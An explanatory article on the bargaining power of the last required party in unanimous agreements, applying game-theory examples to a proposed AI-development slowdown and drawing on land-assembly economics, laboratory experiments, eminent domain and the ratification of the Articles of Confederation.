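# Holdout power of the last required party in AI agreements that need everyone

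## When an agreement needs every party

Holdout power is the bargaining power of a party whose refusal would stop an agreement that others want. It arises when an agreement works only if everyone joins, or when the rules let any member veto it. Economists know it best from land purchases in which a developer needs every plot on a site, and diplomats encounter it in treaties and alliances. It became a practical question for advanced AI companies in 2026, when several of their leaders proposed slowing down together.

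Suppose three AI developers, A, B and C, are racing to build the most capable system. Each would rather slow down and give safety work time to catch up, but only if the other two slow down as well. In invented payoffs, each developer gets 0 if all three race and 4 if all three slow down. A developer that slows down while any rival races loses ground and gets −2, and one that races past a slower rival gets 1. So each developer slows down if it is sure that both others will, since 4 is more than 1, and otherwise races.

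The real proposals somewhat resemble an agreement that needs every party. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, describes each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Two months later, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the speed of recent progress as one of his reasons.

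A *required party* is a state, firm or person whose consent or participation an agreement needs in order to take effect or deliver its benefit. All three developers are required parties here. A party's *fallback payoff* is what it has if there is no agreement, in this case 0. Its *marginal contribution* is the value of the agreement with that party minus the value without it. The full slowdown is worth 12 in total, and a slowdown without C is worth nothing because A and B would call it off, so C's marginal contribution is 12. The same subtraction gives 12 for A and 12 for B. Each can truthfully claim that the entire benefit depends on it, but the three have only 12 to divide among them.

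That leaves a lot of room to bargain. A and B would each give up almost all of their 4 rather than lose the deal. If they can make side payments (money, computing power, a concession on some other matter), C could in principle get anything from just above 0 to just under 12. The least C would accept depends on its fallback payoff. If C were well ahead and expected to gain 3 from a continued race, it would not sign for less than 3.

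### Veto by rule and veto by fact

Sometimes a rule makes a party's agreement necessary. The European Union takes certain decisions only with the consent of every member state, and the World Trade Organization works by consensus, meaning that it adopts a text only if no member formally objects. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) mention in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* that WTO members missed a December 2002 deadline concerning the organization's intellectual property agreement because a single member prevented consensus.

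Other parties are required, whatever the rules say, because the benefit depends on what they do. Disease eradication is the clearest example. An infectious disease dies out in a country once vaccination there reaches a critical level. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* gives this level as 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the average number of people whom one case infects in a population without immunity. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the critical level is about five-sixths of the population. Eradication requires every country where the disease circulates to reach that level, and high coverage in one country does not make up for low coverage in another. Smallpox, for example, returned to Botswana from South Africa after Botswana had eliminated it.

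Either veto can exist without the other. When the World Health Organization first voted on a budget for eradicating smallpox, the motion passed by two votes, so the countries on the losing side had no veto over the programme. But any country where smallpox was endemic could have prevented eradication by failing to vaccinate enough of its people. The opposite would be true of a small firm that trains no advanced models if it joined the three developers as a fourth signatory and the charter required unanimity. The firm would add nothing to the slowdown, but the agreement could not take effect without its signature.

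The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a veto comes from a voting rule, members can remove it by changing the rule or by abandoning the old text and signing a new one among themselves. In Miettinen and Vanberg's bargaining model, unanimity can produce long delays, and requiring the consent of all parties but one removes them because the parties then compete for a place in the group whose votes count. But in that model, the sum to be shared stays the same size whoever votes no. If nothing would be left to share without the last party, as with eradication or the three developers, changing the voting rule gets the others an agreement but none of its benefit.

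Drafters sometimes write a veto by fact into a treaty's entry-into-force clause, which lists the ratifications required before the treaty binds anyone. They do this by naming the states whose absence would make the treaty pointless. A named state keeps its veto until someone amends the text, even if it no longer matters much to the benefit.

### Holdouts, blockers and free riders

Suppose A and B are ready to slow down and C has not signed. Quite different preferences could explain this, and the table gives C's payoffs for each.

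| C is a … | No agreement | C joins on equal terms | C joins on the best terms A and B could afford | A and B go ahead without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 0 | 4 | just under 12 | they would not |
| Blocker | 0 | −10 | just under −2 | they would not |
| Free rider | 0 | 4 | just under 8 | 5 |

A *holdout* is a required party that would gain from the agreement but delays or refuses in order to get better terms. It prefers 4 to 0 but would like more than 4.

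A *blocker* is a required party that refuses because it prefers no agreement to any on offer. In the table, slowing down would make C 10 worse off, perhaps because its investors would leave. A and B gain 4 each, so together they can offer C at most 8, which would still leave it 2 worse off.

A *free rider* stays out because it gets the benefit without joining. The original numbers have to change for this case, because two slow developers must now be enough to make everybody somewhat safer. Suppose A and B get 2 each without C, while C gets 5 because it is safer and still racing. A free rider like C is not a required party, because A and B go ahead without it, although they would like it to join and would pay something for that.

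C's refusal looks the same from outside in all of these cases, and the wrong response can backfire. Paying a holdout brings it in but may teach everyone else to wait for payment too, so it may be better to ensure that waiting earns nothing. A blocker will not accept any sum the others can afford, and warning it that the talks will collapse does not help, because it prefers collapse. The others have to change the content of the agreement, make the absence of an agreement worse for the blocker, or find a design that works without it. With a free rider, the warning of collapse is not credible, because A and B do better by carrying on. They need a way to exclude C from the benefit or penalize it for staying outside.

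A holdout has good reason to pretend to be a blocker. The law-and-economics literature on land has a related problem with what Steven Shavell called "honest holdouts", owners who refuse a price because their land really is worth more than that to them. A negotiator can also make itself look like a blocker by announcing a minimum in public or by sending a delegate with no authority to accept less. If it can't back down from that minimum, the holdout becomes a blocker for that round of talks, whatever it privately prefers.

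*The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, contains a strict test of whether a real blocker deserves sympathy. If no scheme of compensation could win everyone's consent, even if bargaining took no time or effort, then the agreement offered no real common gain. The blocker in the table passes easily, since 4 + 4 − 10 is less than zero and its veto saves the group from a bad deal. The test is harder to apply between states, because they often cannot compensate the blocker with anything it wants. Bargaining also takes time and effort, which is Buchanan and Tullock's own reason for allowing departures from unanimity.

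A required party can also have a free rider's motives. In Barrett's model of eradication, the more the other countries vaccinate, the fewer infections reach the last one, and the less it gains from its own campaign. It considers only that gain, not the rest of the world's, so the effort can fail even when no country is bargaining for better terms. Barrett estimates the benefits of smallpox eradication at about 90 times the costs, yet for the first seven years all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

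It is not clear which of these problems the AI developers have, although the usual label is "prisoner's dilemma". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the label by saying that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. That is equally true of A, B and C in the opening example, who are not in a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party also does better by racing even when everybody else has slowed. If this is true of the AI developers, each is tempted to free-ride and a slowdown needs enforcement. If it is not, they mainly need assurance that the others will slow down too, and the holdout becomes the more serious worry. The employees' statement is compatible with both readings.

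### Why the last party should have more power than the first

Under a unanimity rule, A, B and C all hold the same veto. If they negotiated together and no signature counted until all three had signed, the standard bargaining solution would give equal players equal shares, or 4 each. Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, find the same equal split for a land buyer and two sellers when the buyer can cancel the first purchase if the second falls through. Yet the advantage of settling last is a recurring theme in the literature they review, which starts in the 1970s. They also remark that the exact source of the holdout problem "is not well understood". It is not obvious why the order of signing should matter if the vetoes are equal.

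One possible answer is that the earlier parties have already committed themselves. A and B may have spent money, closed a programme or signed something they cannot leave before anyone turns to C, so failure would now hurt them more than it would have at the start. *Collective hold-up* (2023) studies such a setting, in which each person who agrees to support a leader's project commits that support and leaves the talks, while the others stay uncommitted.

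C's leverage may instead come from delay, which rarely hurts every party equally. A government that can comfortably wait a year will outlast one that needs the agreement this month, and may end up last for that reason. C may also have leverage because the others' terms are fixed. Once A and B have settled what they will give and get, and cannot reopen it, C bargains alone over whatever remains.

More than one of these could affect a given negotiation, and they have different remedies. A contingent commitment is a promise that binds only if named others, or enough others, make it too. It should help when early parties cannot withdraw, but it would do very little against a party that is merely more patient than the rest.

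### Whether limits on dangerous AI need everyone

The argument that an AI agreement needs every party starts from harms that a single developer can cause. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many actors can build powerful AI, whether a system can be misused for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. On this view, safeguards at four companies do not prevent misuse of a fifth company's model. The same argument applies to countries. Axios reports a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, where developers of open-weight models (models that anyone may download and run) are closing the gap.

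An agreement without every party may still be well worth having. Barrett's *Eradication versus control* defines a disease as under control when public policy holds its circulation below the level that people acting on their own would reach. Control saves lives even if eradication never comes. Amodei's September proposals for agreements between governments also come in degrees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves would be harder still.

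The agreements that are easiest to reach may also be the ones that most need every party to join. The ban on helping anyone make biological weapons looks easiest to agree on, but one careless outsider could still provide that help. A speed limit is harder to agree on, but it would gain some time even if only the few leading developers kept to it, as long as nobody behind them caught up.

Even for misuse, the loss from one party's absence depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose five developers each have a model that, without safeguards, carries an independent 10% chance of enabling a catastrophe. (These numbers are again invented.) If no developer joins the agreement, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 41%. If four join, it falls to 10%, so the agreement achieves about three-quarters of the benefit it would have with all five. But if people who want to build a weapon try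 different models until they find one that will help, an agreement among four developers achieves very little, because the would-be attackers all go to the fifth.

These two versions also give the fifth developer different bargaining positions. In *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout*, Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2009) study one buyer who needs objects from several sellers, and find that the outcome depends critically on how much the last seller adds. If the project without that seller is worth more than half of the full project, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer keeps the entire gain, because he has a strong incentive to stop and take the partial project. If it is worth less than half, the results are the same as if the partial project were worthless. Five AI developers are not a buyer and a group of sellers, so the halfway threshold should not be applied to them literally,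 but the direction of the result seems likely to carry over. The more the other four can achieve by themselves, the less the fifth can ask for joining. The fifth developer would therefore probably argue that an agreement without it is useless, and the other four would argue that they could manage. Which side is right depends on how readily attackers would move to the least careful developer.

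## Land assembly: why the last seller can ask for the most

Land assembly means buying neighbouring plots from several owners and joining them into one site. The joined site is often worth more than the separate plots, because a tall building needs a broad base, and its lifts and lobby cost money however little floor space it has. Land assembly is a convenient setting for studying why the order of signing would matter, because there is one buyer, the parties bargain only over money, and it is easy to calculate what each owner gets.

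### Three owners and a developer

Suppose a developer needs three plots owned by Ann, Ben and Carol. Each owner values their plot at 20 and the assembled site is worth 100 to the developer, so assembly creates a gain of 40. The developer buys from Ann first, then Ben, then Carol. It pays each owner immediately and cannot undo a purchase. Everyone knows these numbers, and the developer and each owner split the gain from their deal equally. The set-up is Miceli and Segerson's, but the figures are invented for this example.

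Finding the prices requires working backwards from Carol. Suppose the developer can resell any single plot for 20. When it reaches Carol, it owns two plots with a total resale value of 40. Adding her plot would create a site worth 100, an increase of 60. Carol values her plot at 20, so the deal creates a gain of 40. She gets half of that gain on top of the 20, which makes her price 40. The money the developer paid Ann and Ben doesn't affect this price, because it is gone whether or not Carol sells.

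Ben can foresee this. If he sells, the developer will finish with a site worth 100 and pay Carol 40, leaving 60. If he refuses, the developer can only resell Ann's plot for 20. Ben's plot is therefore worth 40 to the developer and 20 to him, so they split the 20 difference evenly and the price is 30. After paying Ben and Carol, the developer would have 30 left to cover Ann's plot and its own profit. Ann wants at least 20, and they split the remaining 10 evenly, so she gets 25.

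So the sellers gain 5, 10 and 20 in the order they sell, and the developer gains 5. Ann and Carol can each block the project equally well, but Carol gains more because the developer has more to lose when it bargains with her. By then it has paid 55 for plots it could resell for only 40, so it will lose 15 if she refuses. Ann's refusal would have cost it only the 5 it hoped to make.

Now suppose that a partial site is worth nothing to the developer. The gain from Carol's deal rises to 80, and her price rises to 60. Ben's price is still 30, because the developer would have 40 left after paying Carol, and Ben gets his 20 plus half of the rest. That leaves 10 for Ann, who wants at least 20. The developer foresees this and never buys the first plot, so nobody gets any of the 40 that assembling the site would have gained.

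Miceli and Segerson give a general condition for the project to go ahead. With n owners who each value a plot at R, and a developer who could resell a plot for v, the site must be worth at least nR + (2ⁿ − 1 − n)(R − v). The owners need nR in total to sell. The rest is an extra amount that falls to zero if the developer can resell each plot for R. If partial sites are worthless (v = 0), the extra amount for Ann, Ben and Carol is 80, so their site would have to be worth 140. This extra amount grows very quickly with the number of owners. With ten owners who value their plots at 200 in total, the site would have to be worth 20,460.

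This changes if the developer owes nobody anything until all three have signed. It can then walk away from Carol at no cost, just as it could from Ann. The four parties share the gain of 40 and get 10 each, and every plot sells for 30 regardless of the order in which the owners sign.

| | Resale at 20, each sale final | Partial site worthless, each sale final | Payment only if all three sign |
|---|---|---|---|
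| Ann's price (gain) | 25 (5) | at most 10, so she refuses | 30 (10) |
| Ben's price (gain) | 30 (10) | would be 30 (10) | 30 (10) |
| Carol's price (gain) | 40 (20) | would be 60 (40) | 30 (10) |
| Developer's gain | 5 | 0, no purchase | 10 |

A developer can get the result in the last column by reserving a right to cancel, or by buying options, which entitle it to buy each plot at a fixed price within a set time. Both are contingent commitments in practice. Buying the plots one at a time in final sales is enough to give the last seller the biggest share, but the project can collapse only if the developer would also lose money on a partial site. A state that closes a programme before the others have signed a treaty takes a similar risk.

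Even with contingent payment, a developer that has to spend money on plans before it talks to any owner has reason to spend too little. If it buys from three owners in sequence and each sale is final, it keeps only an eighth of any value that better plans add, so it will not spend an extra 1 unless that adds at least 8 to the site's value. With contingent payment, it keeps a quarter. Economists call this problem *holdup*, and unlike holdout, it can happen with a single seller. Miceli and Segerson also point out that firm commitments can be useful, for example to an owner who must decide whether to repair a roof and would like to know whether the sale is going through.

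### Other explanations of holdout

Before this model, economists and lawyers had explained holdout in other ways. Miceli and Segerson quote a 1976 paper by Patricia Munch that attributes the shortage of assembly to "monopoly prices of sellers or high transaction costs or both". Richard Posner gives the same combination. Robert Cooter argues that the advantage of selling last makes owners delay, which raises transaction costs. Victor Goldberg describes the problem as rent seeking, which is effort to get a larger share of a gain instead of creating one.

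Michael Heller emphasizes the number of vetoes. He calls a resource an anticommons when so many people can exclude others from it that nobody manages to use it. On this view, land is easy to split up and hard to put back together. William Strange and Steven Shavell instead blame private information, since a developer that does not know what owners would accept may offer too little even to those who bargain honestly.

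These accounts disagree about what the harm is. If the sellers are monopolists, high prices stop good projects, whereas if bargaining is slow and expensive, the harm is mainly delay. Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, do not treat delay as essential to the problem.

Miceli and Segerson's model leaves out private information, bargaining costs and any choice about when to sell, and the project still fails, so none of these is necessary for holdout. They may still matter in real purchases, and there are separate models of each.

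### Owners who choose when to sell

Carol sells last by luck, but if owners could choose when to negotiate, they would all want to go last. *The Hold-Out Problem* (Menezes and Pitchford, 2000) compares two ways of buying the land. If the developer knows every owner's valuation and makes all of them take-it-or-leave-it offers at the same time, it pays each owner exactly their valuation and keeps the whole gain. If it bargains with one owner at a time, whoever makes the final offer takes the whole gain, so the parties have a reason to delay negotiations.

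The same economists later modeled two owners who can skip the first round of talks (Menezes and Pitchford 2004, *A model of seller holdout*). In this model, holdout can occur only if the owners' objects are worth more together than apart. The stronger this complementarity is, the more likely holdout becomes and the greater the loss it causes.

Miceli and Segerson (2006) model this problem in *A Bargaining Model of Holdouts and Takings*. Their model can be illustrated with a developer who needs two plots, one owned by Dina and the other by Eli. Each owner values their plot at 32, although its market price is 22. The site is worth 100 if the developer gets both plots now and 94 if it has to wait for a second round. Owners who bargain in the same round share the gain equally with the developer. The model then gives these prices.

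| | Eli sells now | Eli waits |
|---|---|---|
| Dina sells now | 44 each | Dina 37, Eli 52 |
| Dina waits | Dina 52, Eli 37 | 42 each |

Dina does better by waiting whatever Eli does, getting 52 instead of 44 if Eli sells now and 42 instead of 37 if Eli waits. The same is true of Eli, so both wait and get 42 each, when they could have had 44 each by selling at once. This is a prisoner's dilemma, unlike the opening example of the three AI developers. Holdout becomes less likely as delay becomes more expensive. If delay cost more than 22 instead of 6, an owner whose neighbour was selling now would do better to sell too, and both would sell straight away.

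In the model, if Dina comes to the table alone, she sells for 37 and the developer is left with 5 after paying Eli. This step looks doubtful, because if she and the developer put off their deal, she would get 42 and the developer 10, so neither has a reason to sign. Eli would then get only 42 by waiting, less than the 44 he could have had. The dilemma therefore seems to require that coming to the table commits both sides to a sale. That would make commitment important here too, even though the model is about timing.

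Delay can also occur when the parties have many chances to make offers. *Multi-person Bargaining With Complementarity* (Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta, 2008) summarizes two models by Cai in which a buyer bargains with one seller at a time. In the earlier model, from 2000, everyone has complete information and the buyer pays cash as soon as a seller agrees. Some delay is unavoidable in that model, and it causes losses even when all the parties are patient. But in Menezes and Pitchford's two-seller model, the loss from delay shrinks to zero as the parties become more patient.

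Cai's 2003 model replaces cash with a contract that pays sellers only when production takes place. With many sellers, the buyer's gain is still close to zero, even though the example above suggests that such a contract should help. The equal split has the same drawback, because a developer facing 39 owners would get a fortieth of the gain. The developer may not go ahead if the project is costly to start.

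### Public and secret offers

Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta criticize Cai's model because the buyer can negotiate with only one seller at a time, and that restriction, rather than holdout, might cause the delay. In their 2009 model, which section one used for its result on the last seller's contribution, the buyer makes offers to all the sellers at once, then the sellers make offers to the buyer, and the two sides keep alternating. The buyer can leave at any point for an outside payoff, which may be tiny.

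Suppose the project is worthless without every seller. If the sellers can all see the buyer's offers, Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta find an equilibrium in which the deal closes in the second period and the buyer keeps about half of the gain. If each seller sees only her own offer, bargaining breaks down and the buyer leaves at once. Sellers who see every offer can believe the buyer will leave if they ask for too much. When offers are secret, that threat is not credible, because the buyer might already have made private deals with the others that make leaving unattractive.

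The good outcome with public offers is unfair. The buyer offers every seller zero, all but one accept, and the remaining seller asks for about half of the gain and gets it. This outcome isn't guaranteed, because the same game also has bad equilibria in which the buyer gives up. In the authors' 2008 version, a buyer who leaves without acquiring anything gets nothing. If the project also needs every seller, patient bargaining leaves that buyer with practically none of the gain, which suggests that the buyer's share depends heavily on having a good alternative to the deal.

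Real developers often prefer secrecy, but this does not necessarily contradict the model, because they may be hiding the project rather than the offers. The American Economic Association's *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (2016) describes how the Walt Disney Company used shell companies in the 1960s to buy thousands of acres in central Florida from hundreds of owners. Nearby prices soared after the *Orlando Sentinel* broke the story in October 1965. Disney hid its project so that owners would not realize how much their plots might matter. In the model, the sellers know about the project and only the offers are secret. The model is probably a closer comparison than Disney for a group of states negotiating a treaty, because they could hardly hide what the treaty is for.

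### Many owners with private valuations

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone knows what each plot is worth to its owner. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the holdout problem is much worse without that knowledge. Kominers and Weyl explain the result this way: any procedure that forces nobody to sell must pay each owner close to the highest value that any owner could place on a plot. Unless everybody is certain in advance that the sale is worthwhile, the chance that it happens falls towards zero as the number of owners grows.

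Suppose each owner's valuation of their plot is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 30, and only the owner knows it. The assembled site is worth 28 per plot, well above the average valuation of 20. The developer offers every owner 28, the most it can pay without a loss, so each owner has a 90% chance of accepting. With three owners, all of them accept about 73% of the time. With ten, this falls to 35%, and with a hundred it is less than one in 30,000. Yet with a hundred owners, the site is almost certainly worth more than the plots' total value to their owners, because the high and low valuations average out. To be sure of buying every plot, the developer would have to offer 30 for each, which is more than the site is worth per plot.

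All the owners in this example state their true valuations, so those who refuse are the "honest holdouts" of section one. If owners can also exaggerate their valuations, each has a reason to, because in a large group any one person's demand is unlikely to make the deal fail. Kominers and Weyl trace this to Antoine-Augustin Cournot, who argued in 1838 that separate monopolists of complementary parts charge more in total than a single merged firm would. This incentive also means that contingent contracts can protect a developer against a loss and still not get the land assembled.

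### Holdout in laboratory experiments

Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, tested whether people actually bargain like this. Their six treatments varied the form of bargaining, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Holdout was common in every form of bargaining and was profitable on average. But it seldom prevented a deal, and groups with several rounds to bargain eventually completed nearly every exchange. By contrast, Collins and Isaac (2012), in *Holdout*, found that holdout can reliably produce large losses.

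*Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) reports that across ten earlier studies, groups failed to assemble the land 9.8% of the time on average. Failure rates ranged from 0 to 59.4%, so the details of the bargaining evidently matter a lot. Many of the designs gave sellers a cost of selling instead of a value for keeping the land, so sellers could earn money only by getting a high price.

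In *Who's Holding Out?*, Winn and McCarter (2016) corrected for this by paying sellers the value of any plot they kept. They recruited 150 students and observed 45 negotiations in each of three treatments. In the basic treatment, one buyer needed plots from two sellers. Each seller privately valued a plot at 50 to 100 points, and the buyer privately valued the pair at 100 to 250. The buyer and sellers had five rounds to reach a deal, and each round without one reduced everyone's earnings by 5%. The buyer owed nothing unless both sellers accepted.

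Participants in this treatment lost 18.1% of the available gains, mostly through delay. Payment was contingent, which should have removed the problem if everyone had known the valuations, so private information seems the most likely cause. Sellers rejected an offer above their own valuation in only 22.6% of cases, while 60% of the buyers' final offers were lower than the offer that would have maximized their expected profit. Assembly failed in nine of the 32 negotiations where it would have been worthwhile, and in four of those nine no seller had held out.

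Winn and McCarter conclude that buyers held out more than sellers did. This may go a little far, because their benchmark for a good offer comes from a one-round game, and they have no firm prediction for later rounds. But the warning about blame is a good one, because the person who refuses is easier to see than a low offer from the other side.

In another treatment, the buyer could instead buy a third owner's plot, worth 80% as much to the buyer as the original pair. Sellers then refused profitable offers in only 6.7% of cases, and the overall loss fell to 11.5%. In an earlier experiment by Cadigan and others, the buyer could choose any two of three plots, much like a treaty that can take effect without all its intended members. All 64 groups made a deal, in fewer than two rounds on average. Outside the laboratory, Edith Macefield refused $750,000 for her house in Seattle, but she was not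 a required party, so the developers redrew their plans and built a shopping mall around the house on three sides.

Other researchers have changed the contract instead. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports a new experiment with refund bonuses. Owners who agree to sell get a bonus if too few others agree and the purchase falls through, so even an owner who expects a neighbour to refuse has a reason to sign. The researchers found that the bonuses reduced the holdout problem.

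Owners can also refuse to sell because they want to free ride, not because they want a better price from the developer. If a new development raises the value of the land around it, an owner may prefer to keep a plot next door and let others sell, even if the developer needs that plot. The experiments in *Land-Assembly and Externalities* isolate this effect. Assembly rates fell when buyers could not afford to compensate sellers for the increase in land value they would miss. When there was enough money in the deal to cover it, sellers added about 65% of the increase to their prices and assembly rates recovered.

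### What Los Angeles developers paid

Evidence from real sales is scarcer, because failed assemblies leave few records. Brooks and Lutz (2016) therefore used an indirect test in *From Today's City to Tomorrow's City*. If nothing obstructed assembly, developers would keep joining plots until large sites were no longer scarce, and a plot would sell for the same price whether or not the buyer planned to join it to others. In Los Angeles, land bought for assembly sold at a premium of 15 to 40%, which suggests that many profitable assemblies are not happening.

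Brooks and Lutz explain their method in an earlier draft, *Sclerosis of the City* (2010). They followed all 2.2 million parcels in Los Angeles County over eleven years. To separate the price of land from the price of buildings, they compared plots bought for assembly with plots in the same small neighbourhood whose buyers soon tore the building down and so had presumably paid only for the land. They also assumed that competition leaves developers with no profit, so all the gain from assembly goes to the sellers. If developers keep some of it, the premium understates the obstruction.

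The premium does not prove that holdout is the obstruction, because zoning could produce the same pattern by preventing large buildings and so making large sites scarce. Plot prices give more direct evidence of bargaining. Within a single assembly, developers paid more per square foot for small plots than for large ones, although a small plot would normally be worth less per square foot. The equal split in the three-owner example would predict this, because a veto is worth the same whatever the size of the plot, so the owner of a small plot gets more per square foot.

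The Los Angeles figures are also averages over sellers and do not show who sold last. Brooks and Lutz cite two earlier studies, one by Chris Cunningham and one by Yuming Fu and Tsur Somerville, which found that the last seller in an assembly receives a premium.

### Compulsory purchase

The usual legal answer to holdout among landowners is to force the sale, but nobody has that power over sovereign states. In the United States, the power is called eminent domain. The Fifth Amendment allows it for public use if the owner receives just compensation, which courts generally take to mean market value. Cunningham (2013) describes strategic holdout as a possible market failure that could justify the power.

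The power to take land can prevent holdouts even if no one uses it. Suppose that after the first round the developer can take Dina's or Eli's plot for its market price of 22, at a legal cost to itself of 3 per plot. An owner who waits then gets 22. An owner who sells at once saves the developer some delay and legal costs, and can ask for a share of the saving. In Miceli and Segerson's model, both owners therefore sell in the first round at a price of 26, and the developer never goes to court.

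But each owner values their plot at 32, and without the threat each would have received at least 42. The project is still a good one, because the site is worth 100 and the owners value the two plots at 64 in total, so the threat mostly moves money from the owners to the developer. The same threat could also let a bad project go ahead. If the site were worth only 60, the developer could still buy both plots for 52 and make 8, while Dina and Eli lost 12 between them. An owner's right to refuse normally prevents this. Without that right, it is hard to tell whether the land is worth more to the developer than to the people living on it.

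Something like this seems to have happened in New London, Connecticut. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed the city to take homes for a private development. Winn and McCarter recount that seven families lost their houses, the developers never raised the money, and the land was still an empty field in 2014. *A Second-Best Mechanism for Land Assembly* (Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro, 2010) describes how Detroit used the same power in the 1980s to assemble a site for a General Motors plant, paying the owners market prices and reselling the land cheaply to the company.

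Forced sales can be expensive even when the project is sound. In 2013 the city of Modesto, California, spent $180,000 on legal fees to acquire a strip of land for $120,000. In the third treatment of Winn and McCarter's experiment, a buyer could force a sale, after which buyer and seller each spent money to influence the price. Sellers refused profitable offers in only 4.3% of cases, about the same as when the buyer had a substitute plot. Yet the participants lost 18.6% of the available gains, as much as with no forced sales, because legal contests and sales of land that was worth more to its owners offset the savings from less delay.

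DeSantis and colleagues describe an experiment by Carl Kitchens and Alex Roomets that gave a similar result when valuations were not private. A buyer dealt with four sellers in turn. In one treatment the contracts took effect only if all four agreed, and in another the buyer could force a sale by paying a court fee. The total gains from trade differed by only 1.5% between the two. Contingent contracts may therefore achieve about as much as forced sales when everyone knows the valuations.

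Some proposals try to make owners reveal what their land is worth to them. DeSantis and colleagues tested two that work through property tax, running thirty negotiations under each and thirty under neither. One rule taxed owners who rejected an offer as if their land were worth the amount offered. The other required owners to declare a price, pay tax on it, and sell to any developer who offered that price. Both rules raised the rate of successful assembly by more than half. The declared-price rule also more than doubled the gains from trade, even though owners overstated their valuations more often than sellers held out in the comparison group. The rejected-offer rule raised the gains by 22.1%, but that difference could have been due to chance.

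Kominers and Weyl would give every owner a fixed share of the sale price. An owner who wanted to change the group's decision would pay a tax equal to the harm the change did to the others. The procedure gets close to full efficiency as the number of owners grows, but it protects each owner only approximately, so some could end up with less than their land is worth to them.

Grossman and colleagues propose an auction that protects each individual owner. Owners also have fixed shares, and each names the lowest payment he or she would accept. The land sells only if the second-highest bid is large enough to give everyone that much. Suppose three owners with equal shares name 20, 20 and 30. The third owner needs a sale price of at least 90 to receive 30, so a second-highest bid of 80 fails, although the land is worth only 70 to the three of them. The auction prevents some good sales, but nobody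 sells at a loss and owners have no reason to lie about their valuations. Grossman and colleagues prove that no other procedure with both properties can do better on average if it must also pay for itself and work without any outside knowledge of what the participants think the land is worth.

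## The Articles of Confederation and the theory of the unanimity rule

Between 1777 and 1790, the American states had to agree on a first constitution, a federal tax and then a second constitution. The first constitution and the tax needed all thirteen states, while the second constitution needed only nine. The same states bargained under both rules within a few years, which allows a comparison of what one reluctant state could do under each.

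### Maryland and the western lands

Congress approved the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, in November 1777 and sent them to the state legislatures. The Articles could not take effect until every state had ratified them. The main obstacle was a dispute over land west of the Appalachian Mountains, much of which Virginia and several other states claimed. The states without claims wanted Congress to take over this land and sell it to pay the war debts, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The Articles of Confederation and Western Expansion* (2022). They also worried that Virginia, already the most influential state, would become even more powerful.

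Most of the landless states gave in. Macmillan's *The Problem of Western Lands* quotes a New Jersey delegate who said his state signed "merely from an absolute Necessity there was of complying to save the Continent". Catholic Textbook Project's *Congress Approves the Articles of Confederation* recounts that by February 1779 only Maryland was still refusing. Maryland came last because, unlike New Jersey, it was willing to wait in the middle of a war. Its signature was worth no more than New Jersey's, just as Carol's plot in the three-owner example was no better than Ann's.

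Maryland had mixed motives for delaying ratification. The Illinois-Wabash company, a group of land speculators, had persuaded the legislature to wait until the state's dispute with Virginia was over. But even a state with no speculators would have had a good reason to settle the land question before signing. Any change to the Articles required the consent of every state legislature. Once Maryland had ratified, Virginia could have vetoed any later attempt to take Virginia's western land, so Maryland would never have been in such a strong position again.

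In September 1780 Congress asked the states with land claims to make "a liberal surrender" of them and "earnestly requested" Maryland to ratify. Land that a state gave up would belong to the nation as a whole. Virginia agreed in early 1781 to give up its claims north of the Ohio River. By then, waiting had also become more dangerous for Maryland. British forces were raiding its coast, and when Maryland asked the French minister for naval help, he urged the state to ratify, according to *Lesson 6 New Governments*. Maryland passed its ratifying act on 2 February 1781, and its delegates signed on 1 March (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2024).

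Virginia's concession and the raids both came just before Maryland signed, so their effects are hard to separate. The concession was still only a promise when Maryland signed. *This Week in Indiana History* (2016) dates the formal transfer to 1 March 1784, exactly three years after Maryland gave up its veto by signing. Maryland seems to have seen the risk that Virginia would not follow through, since it denied in its ratifying act that the Articles obliged any state to guarantee another's exclusive claim to the western lands.

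Maryland's reward, national ownership of the land, benefited all the landless states, whereas Carol, as the last seller of a plot, keeps the extra money for herself. New Jersey gained even though it had signed early and was not blamed for the delay.

### From thirteen states to nine

Under the Articles, major decisions such as declaring war, making treaties and borrowing money needed the consent of nine states. But Congress had no power to tax, so a federal duty on imports required a change to the Articles, which needed the consent of all thirteen. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and that was enough to defeat the duty. Congress proposed a revised version the next year, but it also failed because New York agreed to it in 1786 only on conditions that Congress would not accept.

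The refusals by Rhode Island and New York look more like blocking than holding out. Both states had ports and could tax imports for themselves, so a federal duty threatened revenue they already controlled. Congress could in theory have compensated them, but it had little to offer, since it was asking for the duty because it had no money. Maryland, by contrast, wanted a particular concession and signed when Virginia offered it.

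The 1787 convention wrote a new constitution instead of trying to amend the Articles again. Article VII of the new text made the ratification of nine states "sufficient for the Establishment of this Constitution between the States so ratifying". A unanimity rule lets each member stay out and also lets it stop everyone else. Under Article VII, a state that refused to ratify would still not be bound, but it could no longer stop the others.

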